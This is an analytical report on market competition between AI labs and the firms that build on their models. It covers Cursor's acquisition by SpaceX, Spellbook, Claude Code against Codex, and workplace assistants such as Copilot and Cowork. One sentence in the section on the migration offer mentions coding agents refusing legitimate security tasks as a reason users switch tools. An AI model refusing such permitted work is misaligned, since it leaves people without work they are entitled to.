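The alternative is to train a model, and Cursor released the first of its Composer models in October 2025. A later version, Composer 2.5, is based on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra. Starting from an open-weight model let Cursor skip the most expensive part of training and spend its money on further training for its users' work, of which it had plenty of examples.

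In the example above, suppose the company's own model can handle half the work, at the same computing cost as the lab's model. The company's monthly cost per programmer falls from $80 to $50, and what it keeps rises from $20 to $50. It probably cannot move all the work to its own model, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones and programmers will pay for the best model on hard tasks. Even so, a usable model of its own gives it an alternative when it negotiates with a lab.

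Much richer customers are also trying to cut their Claude bills. Parekh, citing The Information, lists Meta, Microsoft and the coding company Cognition among large Anthropic customers that are building alternatives for this purpose. In October, Hale (2026) reported in *Meta and Microsoft want to stop their employees using Claude* that the two companies also want to reduce their employees' use of Claude. So even Microsoft, which owns Copilot, had staff using a competitor's model heavily enough for it to matter.

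### The sale to SpaceX

Cursor took a third way out by joining a company that trains frontier models. In April 2026 it agreed to develop coding models with SpaceX, the rocket company, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI lab xAI two months earlier. SpaceX agreed to either pay $10 billion for the collaboration or buy Cursor by the end of the year, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX to acquire vibe coding startup Cursor for $60B* (2026). On 16 June, SpaceX chose to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares.

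Before the partnership, Cursor had reportedly been trying to raise money at a valuation of just over $50 billion. Its owners got a higher price than private investors were discussing, even though the product's share of developers was falling. Soni and Sophia reported for Reuters, in *SpaceX locks in $60 billion Cursor deal to close gap with rivals*, that the owners took the price in SpaceX stock, days after a flotation that had valued SpaceX at more than $2 trillion. Their final return depends on how well that valuation holds up. On any plausible outcome, being early paid them extremely well, even though the company kept neither its lead nor its independence.

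Buying Cursor gave SpaceX a popular product through which to sell its Grok models. In July, before the purchase closed, Cursor and SpaceX's AI division jointly released Grok 4.5 and made it available on every Cursor plan.

Two weeks after the deal closed on 14 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would not provide its next model, Astra. Its contract with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI said it could not trust Musk's companies to respect its terms. Earlier in the year, Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had broken those terms by distilling OpenAI's models, which means training its own models on their outputs.

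Suppliers face a risk too, because a lab that sells to a company that trains its own models may be helping that company replace it. OpenAI had other reasons to be hostile, since Musk had sued it and lost in May, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered.

A customer in Cursor's position has little legal protection. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, pointed out that Europe's rules on switching between cloud services protect customers who leave a provider, but not customers whose provider cuts them off. She also thought OpenAI had less leverage than it seemed to, because Cursor already had Grok 4.5. Developers could still have used OpenAI's models in the editor through their own OpenAI accounts, at standard prices.

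OpenAI never carried out the threat. It extended the deadline in November, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. The editor, which SpaceX had renamed Grok Build that week, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* that the deal has stronger protections around the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs. Apparently neither side wanted to do without the other, since a cutoff would have deprived OpenAI of a way to reach many programmers and left SpaceX's editor without some of the models its users wanted.

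### Where Cursor's spending went

Parekh wrote in late October that Cursor had been moving business from Anthropic to OpenAI and Grok since the sale, but he gave no figures or source. The shift to Grok is easy to believe, because SpaceX avoids paying a competitor for any work that Grok does. The shift to OpenAI is more puzzling. For most of that period OpenAI was preparing to leave and was withholding its newest model, so Cursor would have been moving work to older models that it expected to lose within weeks. It may have done so if they were cheap enough, or if the two sides already expected to settle.

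Anthropic's five largest customers, some of which probably resell its models, provided about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra's summary of the company's stock-market filing. All other customers provided 79% of revenue in the third quarter, which implies that the top five's share fell from roughly 29% in the first half of the year to 21%. The top five still spent more in dollars, about $3.6 billion in the third quarter compared with an average of $2.4 billion per quarter in the first half. If Cursor did cut its spending on Claude sharply, other large customers made up for it.

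### Spellbook and Claude for Legal

The same thing has happened in legal software. Spellbook sells software that reviews and edits contracts inside Microsoft Word, and it built many of its features on Claude. At the end of January 2026, Anthropic released an add-on for legal work that could also review contracts. The add-on runs in Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sends Legal Tech Market Warning With New AI Tool* (2026) described the release as a warning to companies whose products added little to someone else's model. In May, Anthropic released 12 more tools for particular areas of law.

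Anthropic could see lawyers' demand for AI both through its own product and through its sales to the legal software companies it was about to compete with. At the May launch, it disclosed that legal work was the top job function among Cowork's heaviest users (Fortune, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pushes Deeper Into Legal Work With Claude Updates* (2026) reported that Claude was also already the favourite model of legal software companies.

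Spellbook then moved much of its model spending to OpenAI, according to a November 2026 Forbes report cited by Sacra. The timing suggests that Anthropic's entry was the cause, but price could also have been a factor, since OpenAI was offering other Anthropic customers large discounts around that time. Switching was also fairly easy for Spellbook. A case study on Anthropic's website describes how Spellbook's engineers choose a model for each feature. In one test, they run the same contract review ten times and score how consistently the model flags the same issues. A company with tests like these can check how another lab's model would affect its product.

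The move kept Spellbook out of competition with its supplier only briefly, if at all. On 17 September OpenAI released its own legal product, which *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) describes as a foundation that both law firms and legal software companies could build on. OpenAI presents this as help for companies like Spellbook, but a law firm that can build its own contract reviewer on Astra has less need to buy one.

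Anthropic's entry may even have brought Spellbook customers. Spellbook gave about 200 demonstrations a week to lawyers in December and about 450 a week after the news about Claude's legal tools, according to Sacra's *AI Headlines Lifted Spellbook Demos*. These figures come from Spellbook itself and count demonstrations, not sales. They suggest that many lawyers first learned from Anthropic that such software existed and then looked for a specialist. Anthropic paid to educate buyers, and Spellbook got some of the benefit. This reverses the free-riding that Lieberman and Montgomery described, in which later entrants benefit from a pioneer's spending.

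### Coding tools from outside the labs kept growing

Menlo's figures are the best reason to doubt that labs drive out the companies that build on their models. Menlo estimates that annual business spending on the labs' own coding agents rose from $1 billion to $24 billion between 2025 and September 2026. Spending on all other coding products also grew, by 2.9 times, to $10 billion. Menlo adds that, excluding the labs' own products, the largest markets for AI applications are still the ones the labs target most, with coding first and general assistants second.

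Coding products from outside the labs lost market share even as spending on them grew. That spending must have been about $3.4 billion in 2025, or more than three quarters of the total, but the share is now 29%. The labs took nearly 80% of the increase in business spending on coding tools. The estimate that spending on outside products grew 2.9 times is also probably too high, as is Menlo's growth figure for the whole market. Labs choose to enter markets that are already growing, so strong growth there does not show that their entry was harmless.

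Menlo's $10 billion is also what customers paid, and the companies that received it had to pay a large part of it to the labs for tokens. If they spent the same share as the company in the earlier example, they kept about $2 billion. A company that runs more of its work on its own model keeps more, so Composer could raise Cursor's profits even if it brings in no new customers.

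## Claude Code and Codex

The $24 billion that Menlo Ventures counts as spending on the labs' own coding agents went to Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The two products are also the closest test of how quickly one lab can copy another. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025. OpenAI released a very similar command-line program about two months later, in April, and added a cloud agent in May, but Codex still had only about 600,000 weekly users at the start of 2026.

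### Who shipped each feature first

Both companies have kept adding each other's features. Those in the table include the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect a model to outside tools and data, and skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and scripts for particular jobs.

| Feature | Released first | Rival followed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line agent | Anthropic, February 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 | 2 months |
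| MCP connections in the coding agent | Anthropic, early 2025 | OpenAI, mid-2025 | about 3 months |
| Agent that runs in the cloud | OpenAI, May 2025 | Anthropic, October 2025 | 5 months |
| Security review | Anthropic, August 2025 | OpenAI, October 2025 | almost 3 months |
| Reusable skills | Anthropic, October 2025 | OpenAI, December 2025 | 2 months |
| Desktop app | Anthropic, November 2025 | OpenAI, February 2026 | over 2 months |

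None of these leads lasted longer than about five months, compared with an average of 3.4 years for pioneers a few decades ago.

Some of the matching features are only roughly equivalent. Anthropic's first security feature was a command that checked a programmer's latest changes for weaknesses, while OpenAI's searched a company's whole codebase and was open only to invited customers. Anthropic later built its own scanner for whole codebases, which Sacra describes as a public beta for enterprise customers.

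Anthropic made some of the copying easy by publishing MCP and the skills format as open standards, which OpenAI could adopt. Open formats encourage other people to write tools and skills for Claude, but these also work with rivals' agents.

### Why Codex started slowly

OpenAI focused first on a cloud version of Codex. *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (机器之心 [Jiqizhixin], 2026) summarises a history of Codex by the American newsletter Every, which interviewed six of the people who built it. The team behind the cloud agent dropped its own command-line prototype after a month, then built the cloud version in about seven weeks. A programmer described a task in ChatGPT, and Codex changed the code on a remote machine, ran the tests and offered the result for approval.

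The cloud agent did well inside OpenAI but badly with customers, who needed hours to recreate their software, permissions and settings on the remote machine. They couldn't correct the agent halfway through a task, and even a follow-up question started a new machine. OpenAI's engineers all worked in the same standard setup, so they hadn't noticed how much work it took for everyone else to use the product. Claude Code ran on the programmer's own computer, where the files and tools already were.

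The command-line version of OpenAI's Codex worked badly on Windows, and basic tasks such as editing files and searching the web were harder than in Claude Code, according to *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business and technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Huxiu adds that OpenAI treated Codex almost as a research project and gave it far less money and attention than ChatGPT.

OpenAI's models were also weaker at this kind of work. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Every that they scored well in programming contests but had no exposure to messy codebases. OpenAI's researchers sat with programmers, watched where the models went wrong and turned the mistakes into training tasks. In January 2026, Every's *OpenAI Has Some Catching Up to Do* (2026) still put Claude Code "in pole position". Its writer did most coding in Claude Code, but also used Codex enough to have just hit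 a usage limit.

The feature table therefore makes OpenAI look faster than it was. OpenAI had a product of the same type within two months but needed roughly ten more to make one that many people wanted, so Anthropic's useful head start was about a year.

### How Codex caught up

Codex began to grow quickly in February 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and a desktop app that let users give several agents separate jobs and check on them. It also advertised Codex during the Super Bowl. GPT-5.3-Codex came out on the same day as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Huxiu reports that the two models tied on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and that OpenAI's was more than 10% ahead on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. According to Every, more than a million people a week were soon using Codex. The model, the app and the advertisement came so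 close together that it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the growth.

In April OpenAI let Codex operate other programs on a user's computer and added more than 90 plug-ins. GPT-5.5, released soon afterwards, used tokens more efficiently, and many users found that Codex cost them less than Claude Code for similar work. OpenAI also gave away a lot of usage by regularly resetting people's quotas before they ran out, and it offered a free plan as well as plans at $8 and $20 a month.

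Codex grew fastest in July, after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and turned the Codex app into the new ChatGPT desktop app. For a few days the published user count rose by almost a million a day. By then OpenAI was drawing on ChatGPT's several hundred million existing users, a complementary asset of the kind Teece described. Anthropic had no consumer product on that scale.

### The migration offer

In May OpenAI tried to win over Claude Code's users. On 7 May it published a guide for developers who might want to move agents they had built with Anthropic's software. Six days later it launched "Switch to Codex", which gave companies that applied within 30 days two months of free use. Tech Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic Coding War* (2026) reports that the free use covered only developers who were not already on an OpenAI business plan. Anthropic replied within hours by raising Claude Code's weekly usage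 limits by 50% until 13 July.

Two free months are worth a sixth of the first year's bill. A company that thinks the two products are equally good and cost the same should take the offer if switching costs less than that.

OpenAI also tried to make switching to Codex easier. By mid-May, Codex's command-line program could find a Claude Code setup on a user's machine and import it, according to *The Codex CLI Agent Migration System* (2026). By June the desktop app could do the same in a few clicks, and in July OpenAI extended the command-line import to cover Cursor, according to *The /import Expansion in v0.145* (2026).

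The tool is possible because the products have become similar. OpenAI's *Import to Codex* matches almost every part of a rival's setup to something in Codex: instruction files, settings, skills, plug-ins, MCP connections, helper agents and the last 30 days of conversations. Users still have to check permissions, sign in again to some connected services and test any automatic scripts, which may behave differently. They also have to find out for themselves which jobs the new model does worse.

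PitchBook (2026), a company that researches private markets, had argued that Anthropic's protection from rivals came less from its benchmark lead than from Claude Code, because customers had built it into the systems they use to test and release software. OpenAI's tool copies a programmer's or project's setup, but someone still has to rebuild the connections to those testing and release systems. PitchBook's argument therefore still holds, but less strongly and mostly for large companies.

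Importing also leaves the Claude Code setup unchanged, so a programmer can keep using both tools. *I tried importing Claude Code's settings and chat history using /import*, by Yuji Nishimura of the Japanese IT company Classmethod, describes keeping Claude Code as the main tool and using Codex alongside it. OpenAI built the import tool to help people leave Anthropic, but it probably also encouraged many of them to use both companies' products.

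The offer had no obvious effect on the number of Codex users. Codex grew from 3 million to 4 million weekly users in about two weeks in April, and then took about four weeks to reach 5 million, which OpenAI announced at the start of June. Codex had therefore done most of its catching up in users before the offer, and the models and the app explain it better. Companies move more slowly than individuals, though, so the offer may have affected revenue later.

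Some users switch coding agents for reasons other than price or quality. A programmer whose agent refuses a legitimate security task needs another that day, and a company that can't let suppliers store its code needs an agent whose supplier promises not to. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) found that seven of 13 coding agents with published enterprise profiles offered to keep no customer data, at least on their enterprise plans. It is hard to measure from outside how many customers leave over refusals or data terms, because spending data doesn't distinguish them from customers who left for a lower price.

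### What the user counts include

OpenAI's user counts for Codex rose more than sixtyfold between January and October 2026, but the later figures include another product.

| 2026 | Weekly users | Products counted |
|---|---|---|
| January | about 600,000 | Codex |
| February | over 1 million | Codex |
| Early June | over 5 million | Codex |
| 21 July | about 10 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| August | about 20 million | Coding and work agents |
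| October | over 40 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |

ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for longer office tasks, shares a usage allowance with Codex. In August the head of Codex announced that Codex alone had passed 20 million users. 虎嗅网's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) later pointed out that internal figures obtained by CNBC gave about the same number for all of OpenAI's coding and work agents together. In June, about a fifth of Codex users were already non-developers such as analysts, marketers and bankers.

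It would be fairer to compare the later totals with the combined users of Claude Code and Anthropic's Cowork. But even comparable user counts would be a poor guide to revenue. August's 20 million users would have brought OpenAI $4.8 billion a year if they had all paid $20 a month, and nothing if they had all been on the free plan.

Anthropic's revenue per user was probably much higher. The market analysis firm Presenc AI put Claude Code at 4.2 million weekly users in the first quarter of 2026, and another firm estimated its run-rate revenue at just over $6 billion at the end of March. That is about $120 a month per user. According to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic's enterprise customers paid less for staff who didn't code, an average of under $75 a month. A million new engineers are therefore likely to bring in far more money than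 a million new office workers, even though both groups add equally to the user count.

### Estimates of revenue

Anthropic has given one useful figure for Claude Code in 2026, saying in February that run-rate revenue had passed $2.5 billion. Later estimates come from TickerTrends, a data firm that projects Anthropic's figure forward using its own tracking data. Huxiu reports these estimates as over $6 billion at the end of March, over $10 billion at the end of April and over $14 billion in June.

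Claude Code then almost stopped growing. TickerTrends put it at $14.3 billion on 6 July and $14.5 billion on 3 August, before it rose to $15.1 billion a week later. Over the latest four weeks, it grew 5.2%, compared with 20.8% for Codex.

The Codex estimate is much weaker. OpenAI doesn't publish Codex revenue, so TickerTrends estimates OpenAI's business revenue and assumes that 45% of it comes from Codex, which gave $8.8 billion in August. If that share stays fixed, the Codex estimate can only rise and fall with OpenAI's business revenue, and it appears to do so. In early July, TickerTrends had Claude Code at 2.4 times the size of Codex, which implies that Codex was at about $5.9 billion and grew by nearly 50% over the next five weeks. (The 20.8% presumably compares averages over two four-week periods.) CNBC reported that OpenAI's business revenue had also grown by about 50% since the start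 of that quarter. The estimate therefore can't show whether the growth came from Codex or from something else OpenAI sells.

Claude Code's apparent slowdown is also puzzling, because Anthropic's total revenue was rising quickly. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the company's total run-rate revenue at $65 billion at the end of July, so Claude Code was less than a quarter of it. According to Huxiu, the total had risen by more than $18 billion in two months. If Claude Code barely grew for half of that time, most of the increase must have come from Anthropic's other sales, such as API access for companies that build their own products. Or TickerTrends' tracking may have missed some of Claude Code's growth.

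The slowdown was probably real, but its size is uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that Anthropic's overall growth slowed in the third quarter, though he expected it to pick up again in the fourth. Competition from Codex is one explanation, but Huxiu prefers the explanation that Claude Code had already won the programmers who were easiest to win. Anthropic's research in June found that Claude Code users spent an average of about 20 hours a week with the product, which leaves limited room for them to use it more, except by running several agents at once.

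### How the $24 billion splits

Menlo's figure for Claude Code and Codex is an annualised rate from September 2026, according to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍！* (岳 [Yue], 2026). It amounts to 70% of business spending on AI coding. Menlo's published total does not separate the two products. The headline of *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) puts one company far ahead of the other, but the article gives no separate amounts.

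TickerTrends' August estimates for the two products add up to $23.95 billion, almost exactly Menlo's total. By those estimates, Claude Code accounted for about 63% of the combined spending and Codex 37%. Their shares of the whole $34 billion coding market would be roughly 44% and 26%.

The close match is partly luck, or the two firms may have used some of the same information. Menlo counts only businesses, while the estimate for Claude Code may include people who pay for it themselves. The split also depends heavily on the 45% guess. Claude Code's share of the two products' combined revenue would be 72% if Codex brought in 30% of OpenAI's business revenue, and 56% if it brought in 60%. Claude Code leads across that range, by 12 to 44 percentage points.

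The size of the market is uncertain too. Gartner's *Leading in Enterprise AI Coding Agents Requires More Than Product Momentum* estimated that businesses were spending between $9.8 billion and $11 billion a year on coding agents in April 2026. TickerTrends's estimate for Claude Code alone was about as high at the end of that month. Gartner and Menlo probably define the market differently, because otherwise it would have had to triple in five months for both to be right.

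### Lost customers or lost growth

Anthropic seems to have kept most of its Claude Code customers while losing much of the new spending to OpenAI. At more than 200 companies tracked by Weave, which analyses the work of engineering teams, the number of active Claude Code users tripled in the first half of 2026 even though the cost per user more than doubled. Many engineers were unwilling to switch despite the cost, according to Huxiu's report on interviews by The Information, which headlined its own article *Anthropic's Claude Code Reigns Despite Rising Interest in Codex, Open-Source Models*. At the software company Workato, Claude Code accounted for 80% of AI coding use and Codex for 20%. JetBrains' summer survey also found that more than twice as many developers used Claude Code at work as used Codex.

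In the week of 23 November 2026, Amplifying attributed 1.9 million public pull requests on GitHub to Claude Code, up 19% in four weeks, and 286,000 to Codex, down 10%. Pull requests are proposed changes to a project's code, and Amplifying counts those that carry some sign of an agent's work.

Amplifying's count exaggerates the gap, because Claude Code marks its work by default and Codex leaves no public mark when it runs on a programmer's own computer. In September 2025 the same count showed Codex ahead by more than ten to one, since it was already opening pull requests from the cloud. The signals also sometimes fail. The latest figures show Google's coding agent Jules falling to nine pull requests in a week, which is hard to believe. Claude Code's own trend is more useful than the comparison, and it suggests that its workload was still growing in November.

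OpenAI gained much more of the new spending than Anthropic. By TickerTrends' estimates, Codex accounted for at least two thirds of the increase in combined Codex and Claude Code revenue between early July and 10 August. Ramp's October data on all token spending showed faster growth at OpenAI than at Anthropic.

Anthropic could still lose some work to Codex without losing revenue, though. A company might move a third of its coding work to Codex, use Claude Code more heavily for the rest and pay Anthropic as much as before. Neither TickerTrends' totals nor the GitHub counts would show that. When companies use several providers at once (multi-homing), a partial loss like this is more likely than a complete break.

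Anthropic also raised usage limits by half for two months without raising the price. Rijo reports that, according to Anthropic's stock-market filing, a task costs 40% less with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5. Some of that saving may come from a more efficient model, so Anthropic's profit on each task may not have fallen. But because customers pay less for the same work, Anthropic needs them to do more of it to keep its revenue from falling.

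AI labs may find it harder to grow their coding business from here. In November Kharazian wrote that engineering teams on Ramp were spending less than at their summer peak, even though they were using AI more. A third competitor, SpaceX's AI division, is also growing quickly. In October, 6.3% of businesses on Ramp paid for its products, up 2.2 points in a month, twice Anthropic's gain. Kharazian expects a three-way race that pushes prices down further. If engineers' budgets stop growing, OpenAI and SpaceX can gain only by taking work Anthropic already has, and switching costs will matter far more than they did in 2026.

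## ChatGPT Enterprise, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Claude Cowork

Coding agents compete mainly on how well they program, and a programmer can try a new one in an afternoon. An assistant for general office work also needs access to a company's email, documents and calendars, which Microsoft or Google usually hosts. If owning the existing software can make up for launching late, that advantage should show in office work.

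OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise, a version of its chatbot with business security and administration controls, on 28 August 2023. Microsoft began selling Microsoft 365 Copilot two months later, as an add-on to the suite that includes Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams. (It is a separate product from GitHub Copilot, the coding tool.) Google and Anthropic followed with assistants of their own:

| Assistant | Launch | Price per person per month at launch | Latest count |
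|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise | August 2023 | Negotiated | Over 7 million seats on all workplace plans, 2025 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | November 2023 | $30 | Over 30 million paid seats, July 2026 |
| Gemini in Google Workspace | In standard business plans since January 2025 | Included | – |
| Gemini Enterprise | October 2025 | $21 to $30 | Over 8 million paid seats, February 2026 |
| Claude Cowork | January 2026 | Included in plans from $100, and from $20 four days later | – |
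| ChatGPT Work | July 2026 | Included in existing plans | Over 40 million weekly users together with Codex, October 2026 |

All of these counts come from the sellers.

### Two years to reach one subscriber in 30

ChatGPT Enterprise had 150,000 users at 260 organisations in January 2024, according to the technology and security news site OODA Loop. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI 2025 report* (2025) put the total for all its workplace plans at more than 7 million seats. Microsoft published its first figure for paid Microsoft 365 Copilot seats, 15 million, in January 2026. *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* (Foley, 2026) compared that figure with the 450 million business subscribers to Microsoft 365.

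Microsoft had started later than OpenAI and sold about twice as many seats. But after more than two years, only one subscriber in 30 had the paid assistant, even though Microsoft already had contracts with all their employers. The 15 million paid seats don't include people who use Copilot Chat, a more basic version that comes with the subscription.

Sales then sped up. Microsoft (2026) reported over 30 million paid seats in July, so Copilot gained as many in six months as in its first two years. Its total was only about 6% of the 470 million Microsoft 365 seats that *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026) reported in October.

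Several things probably helped. Microsoft launched E7, a package that combines Copilot with its premium office licence and tools for managing agents, and the accounting firm EY gave it to 400,000 employees. Microsoft says user satisfaction with Copilot doubled in three quarters. Microsoft also cut prices. Directions on Microsoft (2026), which advises Microsoft's customers, reported in April that many were paying 20 to 40% less than the $30 list price. If every customer got such a discount, 30 million seats would bring in $6.5 billion to $8.6 billion a year, or 2% to 3% of Microsoft's revenue.

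Microsoft gave no new seat count in October and instead discussed selling credits for agents' work beyond what a seat covers (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). From 1 December, small and medium-sized companies on one type of Copilot licence get this billing automatically, with a default limit of 4,000 credits per person per month.

### How a bundle works

If a company with 200 staff that already uses Google Workspace buys an assistant from a lab, it has to agree a new contract, put the lab through a security review, create accounts and connect the assistant to its files. It also has to make sure the assistant respects existing access rules, so that someone who can't open the payroll spreadsheet can't get the figures by asking for them. The company can skip most of this with Gemini because it already has a contract with Google, its staff have accounts, and its files and permissions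 are in Google's system.

Google used to sell Gemini to small businesses as a $20 add-on to a plan that cost $12 a month per employee. In January 2025 it included Gemini in the plan and raised the plan's price to $14. If a lab charged $25 a month per employee for its own assistant, under the old prices that assistant had to be worth $5 a month more than Gemini to each employee. Customers now pay for Gemini whether or not they use it, so the lab's assistant has to be worth $25 more, or $60,000 a year for a company with 200 employees.

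Microsoft still charges separately for the full Copilot. Its customers avoid much of the setup work but pay about as much as they would for a rival's assistant, which may help explain why so few bought Copilot at first.

A company that keeps its documents in Microsoft's or Google's suite can still use another vendor's assistant with them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes how ChatGPT Work connects to Outlook, Teams, SharePoint and Google Drive, and how administrators can limit what it reads and does. Someone still has to set up and monitor those connections.

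OpenAI has also made its products easier to buy. Since 9 November 2026 companies have been able to buy ChatGPT Enterprise through Amazon's marketplace for business software. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise now available in AWS Marketplace* says that eligible purchases count towards what a customer has promised to spend with Amazon. For example, a company that has promised $10 million but is on course to spend only $9 million could use the remaining $1 million, which it would owe anyway, to buy eligible ChatGPT seats.

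### Google's missing sales

When an employee uses Gemini to summarise emails, the employer pays for a Workspace subscription rather than API access. The sale therefore does not appear in counts of API spending such as Menlo's, which gives Google 9%. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, argues that this is partly why Google looks like a distant third, and that it is actually Anthropic's main rival.

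Pejic gives no figure for the missing sales, but Google's seat count allows a rough estimate. At list prices, 8 million Gemini Enterprise seats would bring in $2 billion to $2.9 billion a year. Menlo's estimates imply that American businesses spent about $2.6 billion on Google's API in 2025. Adding the seats could roughly double Google's apparent sales, although the seats are worldwide and large customers probably pay less than list price. Sales of Gemini in Workspace are much harder to estimate, because one could count the $2 price rise, the whole subscription or nothing.

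Bundling does not explain why Google's API share fell from 21% to 9%, though. Google had put Gemini into its standard plans ten months before Menlo's survey in November 2025, so both percentages exclude those sales. Google lost ground among customers who pay by the token, unless many customers replaced API access with a bundled product.

### Cowork and the agents that followed

Anthropic built Cowork after it saw customers using Claude Code for jobs that had nothing to do with programming. According to Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026), the user gives Claude access to a folder and describes a task, such as turning a pile of screenshots into a spreadsheet of expenses. Claude makes a plan, works through it and asks before taking any significant action. The programmer Simon Willison had for some time called Claude Code a general agent in disguise. In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s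 general agent* (2026), he wrote that it mainly needed an interface that would not put other people off.

Cowork came out on 12 January 2026. At first it ran only on Macs and was available only to subscribers who paid $100 or $200 a month (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent*). Anthropic opened it to business plans on 23 January and released a Windows version on 10 February.

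Rivals took between three and six months to respond:

- OpenAI released workspace agents on 22 April, just over three months after Cowork. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes agents that a team builds once and shares, and that keep running in the cloud when nobody is logged in.
- Microsoft made Copilot Cowork generally available in June, after five months. It had announced the product in March and built it with Anthropic, which explains the name.
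- OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, its closest equivalent, on 9 July, almost six months after Cowork. An office that runs on Windows had been able to use Cowork for only five of those months.

It is debatable whether Cowork came first. OpenAI released Operator, an agent that could use a web browser, in January 2025, and The Standard's *OpenAI unveils long awaited super app as rivalry with Anthropic intensifies* notes that Operator later became part of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI was about a year ahead with an agent for general tasks, but Anthropic was first with one that worked directly in a folder on the user's computer, and OpenAI later followed.

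ChatGPT Work then spread quickly. It and Codex together had more than 35 million weekly users by 30 September, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), a report on OpenAI's developer conference. OpenAI had put the agent into an app that people already had, and on desktop even free users could try it. Like Microsoft, OpenAI had distribution, but it came from people's habits rather than from contracts with their employers.

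### The fall in software shares

Investors saw Cowork as a threat to companies that sell ordinary business software. On 30 January Anthropic released a set of add-ons for it, including the legal one that competed with Spellbook. On 3 February shares in software and data companies fell, with Thomson Reuters losing about 16% and LegalZoom about 20%. The wider sell-off removed roughly $285 billion of market value and became known as the "SaaSpocalypse", after software as a service (SaaS), or software sold by subscription.

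The worry was partly that customers would need fewer seats. Suppose a customer pays $100 a month for each of 1,000 employees to use a sales database. If agents take over enough of the work that only 700 people need to log in, the software company loses 30% of its revenue from that customer, even though the customer relies on the database as much as before. A customer might also use an agent to build its own replacement for the database.

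Menlo Ventures argues that AI is mostly expanding the market, because 55% of the past year's increase in AI spending came from new budgets. That implies the other 45% came from existing budgets for software and staff. Menlo puts the total increase at about $144 billion, so the 45% share would be around $65 billion a year. Even if the true figure is much smaller, some software companies and employees are losing a lot of money to AI.

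Which companies lose seems to depend on where the customer's data is stored. By Menlo's count, established software firms have 91% of the AI market in IT departments and 68% in human resources, and are gaining share in both, but they have 4% in coding. An HR system holds confidential records under complicated access rules, whereas a programmer's files are in a folder that any agent can read. Office assistants seem to fall in between. Menlo estimates that businesses spend $25 billion a year on chatbots, and $9.5 billion on AI assistants from companies other than the labs. If the $9.5 billion is part of the $25 billion, the labs have 62% of that market, compared with 71% of coding.

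Microsoft has done well so far. Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) shows revenue from its business office suite and related cloud products up 17% in the quarter to September, with 5% more paid seats. But the company also reported weaker sales of a cheaper office licence and of stand-alone products, and said it was still working out how its sales staff should balance these with Copilot and E7.

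### What staff use when they can choose

Seat counts measure what employers buy, but workers are much less likely to use Copilot as their main assistant when they have a choice. Recon Analytics, an American research firm, surveyed US workers around the start of 2026. About two thirds of those whose employer provided only Copilot used it as their main assistant. Where the employer also offered ChatGPT and Gemini, only 8% mainly used Copilot, and most chose ChatGPT.

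Many of these people had probably used ChatGPT at home before their employer bought anything. If they preferred it out of habit, OpenAI has a first-mover advantage that a bundle does not remove. If they preferred it because they found it better, the advantage lasts only until Copilot improves. Microsoft's later figures give some support to the second explanation. The company says that daily use of Copilot grew more than fivefold in the year to October 2026, but it does not say how many people use it daily or how many of them had another assistant available. An employer that pays for three assistants and finds that its staff use only one can also easily save money by dropping the other two when their contracts come up for renewal.

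Microsoft has dealt with the quality problem partly by using other companies' models. It added Claude to Copilot in September 2025, despite having invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. By October 2026, 90% of Copilot queries went through an automatic mode that chooses a model for each task. Microsoft could sell an agent like Cowork without training a model as good as Anthropic's, because it could buy access to one.

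A lab whose model is used in Copilot gets work from companies that might never have signed a contract with it. But Copilot's users may not know whose model answered them, and Microsoft can send the next task to another one. According to Millward, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told analysts that this kind of routing makes models compete for every prompt.

Some of that competition comes from Microsoft itself, which aims to match leading models within three to six months of their release, at a fraction of the training cost. In July Microsoft said one of its own small models was about as good as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at the most common Excel tasks, and much cheaper to run. If customers agree, the labs will keep only the harder tasks, and only while their models are noticeably better at them.

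## Replit, Rippling and the discounts of 2026

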